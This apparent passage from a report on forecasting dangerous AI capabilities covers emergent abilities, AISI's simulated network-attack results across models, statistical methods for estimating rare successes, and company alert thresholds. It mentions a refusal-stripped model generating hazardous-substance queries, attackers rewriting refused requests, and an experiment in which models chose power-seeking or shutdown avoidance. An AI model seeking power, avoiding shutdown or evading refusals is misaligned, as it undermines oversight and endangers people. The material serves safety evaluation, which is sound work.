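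Real steps are seldom independent. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, while an early mistake may make every later step fail. Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose that 31 steps each succeed 99.5% of the time and the last succeeds only 5% of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 4% of the time, roughly as it would if every step had a 90% success rate. But if the next model can do the hard step reliably, the overall rate will jump straight to about 86%.

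### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about such jumps for years before agents could attempt 32-step tasks. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the argument to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results, and they listed 137 such abilities. Three-digit addition is a well-known example from other research that year. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

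Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring had created many of these jumps. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so steady improvement per digit can look like a sudden leap, as in the table above. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores rose smoothly. They also used more test questions and found that models that had seemed to lack an ability were already doing slightly better than chance. This second finding is more useful for early warning because it means that evaluators could have found rare successes before the apparent jump.

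Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps disappear. They point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. A smooth score can therefore give credit for useless answers. Du and colleagues scored models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, which changes smoothly, and still found jumps on two sets of exam questions.

A 2026 explanation from Zhao and colleagues partly reconciles the two sides. They trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on counting and addition, varying only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some models learned the task and others did not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, though any single run could look like a sudden breakthrough or a failure. A company normally trains only one model of its largest size, and if that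 model fails, another of the same size might have succeeded.

Sun and Wang examined thousands of openly available models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transitions in average scores. Particular skills could still improve suddenly, since each benchmark combines many of them.

All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Partial credit is still useful if it measures real progress towards the result. But it can't always replace the all-or-nothing score, because the event that matters may itself be all-or-nothing. For example, an intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps may still not control the network.

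### Fine-tuning weaker models to predict stronger ones

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether best-case results predict ordinary ones. They fine-tuned weak models on examples of a task, which is a strong form of elicitation, and used the results to predict when stronger models would manage the same task from an ordinary prompt with a few examples. Fine-tuning gave them results to extrapolate from even when the weak models otherwise did no better than chance.

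They used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and had copies saved at many points during training. With ordinary prompts, the smallest models scored at or near chance on all four benchmarks, while the two larger ones rose above chance before the end of training. The method had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the saved copies of the smallest model on different amounts of task data.
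2. For each amount, find the point in the model's original training at which the fine-tuned copies begin to improve.
3. Fit a curve that relates this point to the amount of data.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, where nobody has fine-tuned anything.

They measured progress in training by the model's loss, its error in predicting text. If E is the loss at which performance begins to rise and D is the number of fine-tuning examples, the curve is

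E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where the fitting program chooses k, α and C. More fine-tuning data made the ability appear in weaker models, so the curve has a slope to extrapolate.

On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value in the researchers' units. The researchers then removed the small models' best saved copies to see how early the method would still have worked. The table shows how much more training compute the first successful larger model had used than the best model used to make the prediction. The last column roughly converts this gap into time for a developer that quadruples its training compute every year.

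| Benchmark | Compute ahead | Lead time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These are the best cases. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed although an earlier one had succeeded. All four tests were retrospective, because the larger models already existed. Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that a model in the same family would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

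The method assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, but later work has shown that this might not hold. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues gave Llama 2 further training in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian, with and without some English. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice questions differed by up to seven points. The survey also describes a newer forecasting method by Chen and colleagues, which predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within 5% and 10% respectively. These models are small by current standards, and the tasks were far shorter than a simulated network attack.

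Snell and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may help less where an agent must combine many skills, which most tasks of interest to early-warning evaluators require. They also do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. Their results are good evidence that a best-case success can precede an ordinary one by a predictable interval, but they come from question-answering, and the interval was at most about one generation of models.

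### "The Last Ones", from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview

The best record for an agent task comes from "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step network attack. The agent starts with access to a company's network and has to get from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, and later revised the estimate to 20.

AISI has run the same exercise on successive models. The table combines results from its study of seven models, from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and from its May 2026 update.

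| Model | Token budget | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | up to 100 million | not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | up to 100 million | not given | 3 of 10 |

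In the study of seven models, the last of which was Opus 4.6, the best single run completed 22 steps. About two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in most attempts, and a second company's model could also finish it.

The increase from three complete attacks to six may be due to chance, because ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a constant success rate of 45% could easily produce either result. But the increase from no complete attacks by any model to 12 in 30 attempts is too large to be due to chance.

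### What the best run foretold

In the 22-step run, an existing model completed more than two-thirds of the steps in one continuous attack. Opus 4.6's average of 9.8 steps at the smaller budget made a complete attack look much further away. That average had grown by about eight steps in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. At the same pace, it would reach 32 in about four years. If it kept doubling every seven months, as it had on average over the period, it would take a year.

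Neither projection fairly forecasts the first complete attack, because an average of 32 steps would mean that every attempt succeeds. The token budget also explains part of the difference, since the same model averaged 16 steps with ten times as many tokens. But an average is still hard to use as a warning, because the first complete attack comes long before the average reaches its maximum, and the average alone does not show how long before.

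The best run was also an imperfect guide. AISI estimated that the run's 22 steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the full task, so more than half of the work remained. An evaluator who measured progress by human time could reasonably have expected to wait more than two months.

If all 32 steps were equally likely to succeed and each run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would mean a success rate of about 95% per step. About one run in five would then finish the attack, and one in three would get past step 22. But Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, and no run in the earlier study passed step 22. This pattern fits a few hard steps late in the attack better than 32 equally hard ones, which may explain why the end came so quickly. However, some runs may have run out of tokens.

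The results for Mythos Preview also fit this explanation. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten attempts, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. The new model seems to have done better because it could sometimes get past the point where earlier models stopped and then finish the attack.

AISI's other exercise, "Cooling Tower", gave much less warning. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the earlier study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run reached three. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it either, and AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the newer version had completed the exercise in three of ten attempts.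 The best run in the earlier study had got less than halfway, and the useful clue was where the first version of Mythos Preview had stopped. If an agent fails at an obstacle that has little to do with the rest of the task, a better version that gets past it may soon complete the whole task.

The newer version was another checkpoint (a saved copy from the same model's training), so the improvement did not require a new model. An evaluator who tests once per release could miss a change this large, and a model that first succeeds at a task at release may succeed much more often only weeks later.

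AISI's test network has no defenders, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already has access. These results do not show that the attack has become routine outside the laboratory. AISI plans exercises with active defences, for which first successes will have to be counted anew.

### An estimate from time horizons

Two exercises are too few for a general estimate of lead time. METR's time horizons cover many more tasks and allow a rough comparison between success rates of 50% and 80%.

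GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 3.6 hours. Mythos Preview, which METR added to its series in May 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The success rate on tasks of a little over three hours therefore rose from about 50% to about 80% in roughly nine months.

The curve METR fits gives a similar answer. It implies that the odds of success on a task of fixed length are (h/t)^b, where h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the task's length and b is the steepness of the curve. If h doubles regularly, the time needed for success to rise from a rate q to a higher rate r is

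time = doubling time × log2(odds at r / odds at q) / b

The odds are 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4 at 80%, so with b = 1, going from 50% to 80% takes two doublings of the time horizon. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. At 4.2 months per doubling, two doublings take 8.4 months. The table extends the calculation to other success rates and compares it with METR's faster estimate of 89 days per doubling.

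| Change in success rate | Doublings | At 4.2 months each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 3.2 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 50% to 80% | 2 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 50% to 95% | 4.2 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 50% to 99% | 6.6 | 28 months | 19 months |

At the slower pace, a first success in ten attempts would come almost two years before 80% reliability, if it reflects a true success rate of about 10%. Planners should not count on having that much time. The two methods use the same data, so their agreement only weakly confirms the estimate, and several uncertainties affect both.

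METR made a correction in March 2026, between the two measurements, but lowering the GPT-5 figure by a fifth would shorten the estimate by only about a month. Measurement error has a larger effect. METR's interval for GPT-5 is two to eight hours, which corresponds to lead times of about five to 14 months if the doubling time is 4.2 months. Error in the Mythos Preview figure would widen this range.

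The estimate is also an average over tasks of similar length, which can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The lead time for a particular task can therefore be very short or very long. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview went from 30% to 60% within a few weeks. With b = 1 and a doubling time of 4.2 months, the formula would give almost eight months. Chance may explain part of the difference.

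Another AISI result falls between the two. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. Going from a first success on any task to frequent success across the set therefore took a year, although the later tests allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, which would have helped.

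The lead time may be longer for some kinds of work. In their survey of earlier open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues report that agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have time horizons ten to a hundred times shorter than those of agents that work with text. If both time horizons doubled every 4.2 months, screen-based work would lag text-based work by 14 to 28 months.

All these figures measure reliability, which does not determine who can use an ability. Companies can restrict access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If models take nine months to rise from one success rate to another, the public could therefore wait even longer for a model that good. Defenders should not rely on that extra delay, since GPT-5.5 matched the first complete attacks within weeks.

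### App Store submissions since the CRUX warning

After its agent published an app with almost no help, the CRUX team warned Apple that app stores might soon receive thousands of apps submitted autonomously by agents. Submissions have since risen sharply, but it is much less clear how many came from autonomous agents.

Apple received 9.1 million app submissions in 2025, including updates, or about 175,000 a week, and rejected about 23% of them, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. In April 2026, the Croatian news site tportal's *Stotine tisuća novih aplikacija stižu na App Store* cited Apple's figure of more than 200,000 a week over the previous 12 weeks. By October, Apple was handling 378,000 a week, more than twice the 2025 average, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026).

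The number of new apps shows the same trend. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* uses data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to compare the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. In July, Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store* reported Sensor Tower's estimate of about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

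But the rise began before the experiment. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) reported 24% more new apps in 2025 than in 2024. The usual explanation also differs from the one CRUX had in mind. Apple (2026) attributes the surge to powerful AI development tools, and Digital Trends describes people with no programming experience who use such tools to build and publish apps. One of its examples is a Chicago engineer who spent seven weeks on his first app and about one week on his second. He had much more help from AI than earlier developers had, but he was still in charge of the process.

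Nobody has published a count of submissions by agents acting alone. Five thousand a week would be only 1.3% of the current total, so the overall figures can't show whether there are thousands or almost none. Apple is best placed to find out, for example by looking for accounts that submit many similar apps at regular intervals, and it could publish an estimate without revealing how it detects them.

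Parts of the process seem to have become ordinary. The Rundown University's *Submit Your iOS App to the App Store With ChatGPT Work*, a commercial guide for beginners, tells readers to have an agent run their app, take six to ten screenshots and write the store description. These are some of the jobs the CRUX agent did. The guide is weak evidence of how many people work this way, and it assumes the reader already has a working app, but it suggests that this part of the demonstration no longer requires a research team.

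The predicted strain on reviewers has appeared in some form. Small game developers told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple's approvals, which used to take a day or two, now sometimes take weeks, while Google's have not slowed down. Apple says its average review time is still 1.5 days, though some new apps need longer. It has expanded automation, strengthened abuse detection and added safeguards against repeated submissions with the same unresolved faults. The CRUX team was right that app stores needed to prepare for more submissions, but its more specific forecast, that agents would submit thousands of apps on their own, remains unconfirmed.

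### Successes that did not become routine

The cases above are a biased sample, because people remember the first successes that later models made routine, and evaluators rarely revisit the others. There seems to be no systematic record of first successes that never became routine, so nobody can say what share of all first successes become routine or how likely the next one is to do so.

Models can lose emergent abilities after gaining them. When Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a new language without any English, within 2,000 training steps it almost completely lost its ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Adding some English preserved more than 94% of that ability. Berti and colleagues describe other experiments in which small models developed the same ability early in training and later replaced it with another strategy. These changes happened within single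 models, and a developer that noticed such a loss in a commercial product would probably correct it, but they show that a later version can lack abilities that an earlier one had.

A success can also stay rare for reasons that have little to do with the model. The agent may have relied on expert guidance that ordinary users cannot supply. If it exploited a software flaw, the maintainers may fix that flaw, though the agent may find others. If it published an app, reviewers may learn to recognise its submissions.

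If autonomous App Store submissions stay rare, the CRUX experiment will look like a success that never became routine, and the statistics won't show whether agents found the work too difficult or Apple's new safeguards stopped them. To find out, evaluators would have to repeat the original task with each new model and record the cost, the number of attempts and the human help. AISI has done much of this for its two simulated attacks, so "The Last Ones" gives a clearer picture of lead time than the App Store does.

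## Estimating rare successes from few attempts

Evaluators can warn earliest if they can measure a success rate while it is still 1% or less. This is difficult because long tasks are expensive, so they may run each one only five or ten times.

### What a few runs can show

Suppose a model fails a task in all ten runs. If its true success rate were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 26%. After n failures and no successes, the general formula is

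upper limit = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times. A model that failed all five runs of a task could still have a success rate of almost 50% on it. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 straight failures, which would cost $300,000 at the App Store experiment's price of $1,000 per run.

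A few successes leave almost as much uncertainty. In its first result on "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with true success rates from about 7% to 65%. An evaluator would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

Averages over a whole benchmark are more precise, but the score from a single run can still mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even when they set the models to always choose the most probable token. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences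 led to different strategies.

The limits in the table also assume independent runs, so ten failures with the same broken tool reveal little more than one would.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Evaluators can get more information from the same budget by dividing a task into stages. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating the probability of rare successes. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods that year in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

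In the milestone method, evaluators define stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. They run the agent several times on each stage, starting it as though it had already completed the earlier ones. The starting point can be a solution written by a person or one of the agent's own successful runs. The estimate for the whole task is then

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × ... × P(last stage, given the one before)

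Suppose a task has three stages and the agent succeeds at each 10% of the time, so it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who made 300 complete runs would have about a 75% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead ran each stage 100 times, they would see about ten successes per stage and get an estimate of the overall success rate close to 0.1%.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They chose tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, and which combined command-line work, programming, logic and mathematics. They used GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo for easier tasks, and made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone.

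They first counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The estimates were good under this rule, and only one task's measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. But when they counted any run with a correct final answer, the method consistently underestimated the success rates, and seven of the ten measured rates fell outside the intervals.

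The estimates were too low because agents can reach an answer by routes other than the expected one. An agent repairing a large program, for example, can often fix the faults in several orders, but the milestone method counts only one. If an agent has a 1% chance of success by the expected route and a 4% chance by one nobody foresaw, the method misses most of its chance of success. This problem is probably worse for open-ended tasks than for the ones Højmark and colleagues tested, which they chose to suit the method.

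A hundred complete runs cannot measure a rate much below 1%, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error would be for a success rate of one in 100,000.

### Letting an expert choose each step

For tasks that an agent cannot complete even in stages, Phuong and colleagues proposed "expert best-of-N". At every step, the model generates N possible continuations, and the evaluators sort them by how probable the model considers them. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the choices have positions i1, i2 and so on in these lists, the estimated chance that the model would succeed alone is

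P(task) = 1/(i1(i1 + 1)) × 1/(i2(i2 + 1)) × ...

A first choice contributes a factor of 1/2, a second choice 1/6 and a third 1/12. The factors shrink because an expert who has to look further down the list is giving the model more help.

The flaw is that the factor can never exceed 1/2, even when almost every continuation would have worked, so a model that can easily complete a ten-step task by itself gets an estimate of at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. On the same ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were always too low and had little relation to the measured success rates.

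The method can still find a path to success that the model would rarely take alone, so it is useful for a best-case demonstration but not for estimating the probability of success.

Both methods tend to underestimate, so a high estimate is a better reason to raise an alert than a low estimate is to cancel one.

### When every milestone run fails

A developer may also want to know what to conclude if the agent fails at every stage. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examined such a result from the original experiments in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. In the "Implement paper" task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of a single complete run succeeding.

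An attacker can try many times, so the risk depends heavily on how much progress they keep after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts someone could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at one milestone as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, their estimate is at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the estimate is only ten.

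The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, four successes in a row happen about once in 17,000 tries. But an agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them within ten attempts is about 0.8%. This may be closer to a real break-in, because an intruder who fails to enter the next computer may still have the passwords stolen from the last one.

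Even the limit of ten attempts depends on assumptions that the test doesn't check. The agent must have no other route to the goal, must not improve with practice, and must do no better from positions it reaches itself than from those the evaluators prepared. The milestones also must not share a hidden cause of success, such as a tool that works in only 10% of sessions. Testing two stages separately would then suggest a 1% chance of passing both, but the chance in a single session is 10%.

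### Forecasting rare outputs from the riskiest queries

Rare outputs pose a related problem, because a developer may test a model on a thousand queries before the public sends it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave over the larger number of queries.

The method starts with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance p that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. The elicitation probability is more informative, because two queries that have not yet produced the behaviour may have chances of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

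In a large set of queries, the most dangerous few often account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, -log(-log p), which spreads out very small probabilities and rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest of m represents about one query in m, the second highest one in m/2, and so on.
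4. Fit a straight line, score = c + d × log n, where one query in n has at least that score.
5. Extend the line to the larger number of queries and convert the score back with p = e^(-e^(-score)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They explain why they expect this pattern but don't prove that it must hold for language models.

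Suppose a company wants to know how often its cooking assistant will answer in rhyme. It tests 1,000 questions. The fitted line gives the first two rows of the table, and extending it gives the last two.

| One question in | Score | Chance of a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | -2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | -1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | -1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | -1.36 | 2.1% |

Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would very probably produce no rhyme. But among 100,000 questions, the company should expect the worst one to produce a rhyme about once every 50 times it is asked. Even if customers ask each question only once, the riskiest 1% alone give about a 40% chance of at least one rhyme. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

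### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They made these forecasts for two Claude models and their two base models.

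For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses it to estimate the extremes. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, with the equivalent factors in brackets. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which models given different standing instructions chose between a harmless action and a misaligned one, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

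| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (4,500 times) |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 (19 times) | 2.5 (330 times) |
| Share of instructions leading to a misaligned choice | 1.05 (11 times) | 4.1 (13,000 times) |

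The straight-line method was better in every row, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. Its average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved with more queries, because ordinary queries provide little information about the extreme ones.

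The direction of the error also matters for a warning system. The straight-line method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight-line method errs towards false alarms, which are usually less harmful than missed warnings.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate in a single pass from the probabilities the model gives to each token. But a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in three out of four cases they correctly predicted when the highest probability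 would pass 50%. These results are encouraging, although an answer can contain a key term without being useful.

The method relies on only ten values, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast. The tests extrapolated by at most three powers of ten. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which is false when an attacker studies each refusal and rewrites the request.

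### The same model used more, or a stronger model

Jones and colleagues predict only what happens when the same model receives more queries or makes more attempts, not what a stronger model will do with the same number. These two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse.

In the cooking example, the company could use the line to plan for a hundred times as many customers, but not to predict how the next version of the assistant would behave. New training could raise every probability, lower them all or change which questions are risky. Similarly, a thousand more runs of the first version of Mythos Preview would have measured its success rate precisely, but would not have shown how often the next version would succeed.

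Forecasting how a stronger model will perform requires results from several models. Pimpale and colleagues extended trends across models, and Snell and colleagues used fine-tuned models. Precise measurements of rare successes could improve such trends. If three successive models succeeded at a task 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the time, precise measurements would show rapid growth, while ten runs of each model would probably produce only failures. But a forecast from these three points could still be wrong about the next model.

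Jones and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to agents. Evaluators can calculate the probability of a sentence in one pass, but an agent can complete a network attack through many sequences of commands, and the results depend on how the network responds. A benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of what attackers will try, so evaluators can infer little about the hardest task in 10,000 from the hardest in a set of 71.

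### Other ways to measure very small probabilities

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow the methods physicists and engineers use to simulate rare events, such as structural failures. Two papers from 2026 apply such methods to language models.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which researchers alter a model so that the rare event happens more often, then correct for the change. If the alteration makes a particular output 100 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a success. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but it fails if the altered model rarely produces the event in the way the original usually does. The estimate will then usually be too low, and will jump when such an output does occur, because that output is weighted so heavily. Researchers therefore need to know roughly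 how the original model produces the event, just as they need to know the likely route to success when they use milestones.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly discards the samples furthest from the event and replaces them with variations on the closest ones. Unlike the milestone method, it does not require a person to fix the stages beforehand, but it needs a measure of how close each sample is to the event. Closeness is difficult to define for an agent that may be one insight away from a solution without showing it.

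Both methods estimate how likely an event already is, so neither forecasts what a later model will do.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

An evaluator may be able to make only ten attempts at each task but want to predict how many tasks the model would solve if given a thousand. The usual approach is to measure pass@k for small k, plot it on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points are all calculated from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much less certain than others. The curve may also become straight only at values of k too large for the evaluator to test.

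They instead estimate how success rates vary across problems. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and fit these to the number of successes on each problem. They also give more attempts to the hardest problems, because pass@k at large k depends mostly on the share of problems with success rates near zero.

Suppose a model averages 2% on a benchmark, with α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, so most problems have success rates close to zero and a few have much higher ones. The method predicts that the model would solve about 27% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts. If every problem had a 2% success rate, the prediction would be 87%.

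Kazdan and colleagues compared their predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per problem and found the predictions more accurate than those of the straight-line method. But they assume that every problem has some chance of success, so the predicted share always approaches 100% as k grows, even if some problems are impossible for the model. They also exclude agents that learn from earlier failures, as many do in practice.

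A small token budget creates a different problem, because some attempts are cut off and nobody knows how they would have ended. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats correct answers, wrong answers and unfinished attempts as separate outcomes. In three attempts at one problem about prime factors, the same small model answered correctly after 1,478 tokens, answered wrongly after 3,032, and was still calculating at the limit of 4,096. The paper adapts methods that medical statisticians use when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

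Their model uses the text of a question to predict the chance of a correct answer within any token budget up to the limit in its data. Combined with Kazdan and colleagues' approach, it also predicts success over as many as ten attempts. But it does not predict beyond that token limit, and the researchers tested it only on MATH, a set of competition problems. It therefore cannot yet predict how an agent tested with 2 million tokens would perform with 50 million.

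A relationship fitted to one model may also not hold for the next. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often gain more from large budgets, so an evaluator who applied an older model's curve to a new model's small-budget results could underestimate what the new model can do.

To test any such method convincingly, evaluators would publish the forecast before making the expensive runs. They could make five attempts at each of 100 cyber tasks with 2 million tokens, then predict the share of tasks the model would solve at least once in 100 attempts with 50 million. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, checking the prediction would cost around $100,000. The evaluators should report results separately for tasks the model failed in all five initial attempts, because a warning about those tasks depends most on the forecast. They should also repeat the test on a newer model without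 refitting the method to that model's expensive runs, and publish how often the forecasts were too low.

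## What happened when alerts were raised

Even a good estimate of a rare success protects people only if a developer acts on it. Since early 2025, three companies have either announced that a model had passed an alert threshold or added safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. The table lists the main cases.

| Date | Model | Field | Company's judgement at the time | Did the model reach the danger level? |
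|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Past the alert threshold | No, according to Google |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Biology | Stronger safeguards as a precaution | Unsettled |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology | Stronger safeguards as a precaution | Unsettled |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cannot rule out the critical level | No, according to Google |
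| November 2025, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Past the alert threshold | No, according to Google |
| August 2026 | Astra | Cyber | Cannot rule out the Critical level | Yes, according to OpenAI |

### Google's cyber alerts

Google's first alert came from a set of about 50 cybersecurity challenges, which covered scouting a target, building tools, using them and staying hidden. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the March version of the model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. The difficulty ranges from the level of a college student (easy) to that of an experienced professional (hard).

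Google judged the model below the critical level, which it defined at the time as cutting the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold. But the model had passed the alert threshold, and Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within a few months. It planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Google later repeated some of the tests on the May version, got about the same results, and again placed the model below the critical level.

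The public learned of the alert weeks after the model was released. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released the model in late March without a safety report. On 16 April, Google published the model's first card, which promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon, and by 9 May the card included the results. The delay did little harm if Google was right that the model was not yet dangerous, but otherwise it left people defending networks unaware of the risk for weeks while attackers could already use the model.

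In November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported a score of 11 out of 12 on the hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google had expected this test to become too easy for its models and had developed 13 harder challenges with an outside firm, each a complete attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, so Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not reached the critical level. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, reported the same conclusion for a more capable model.

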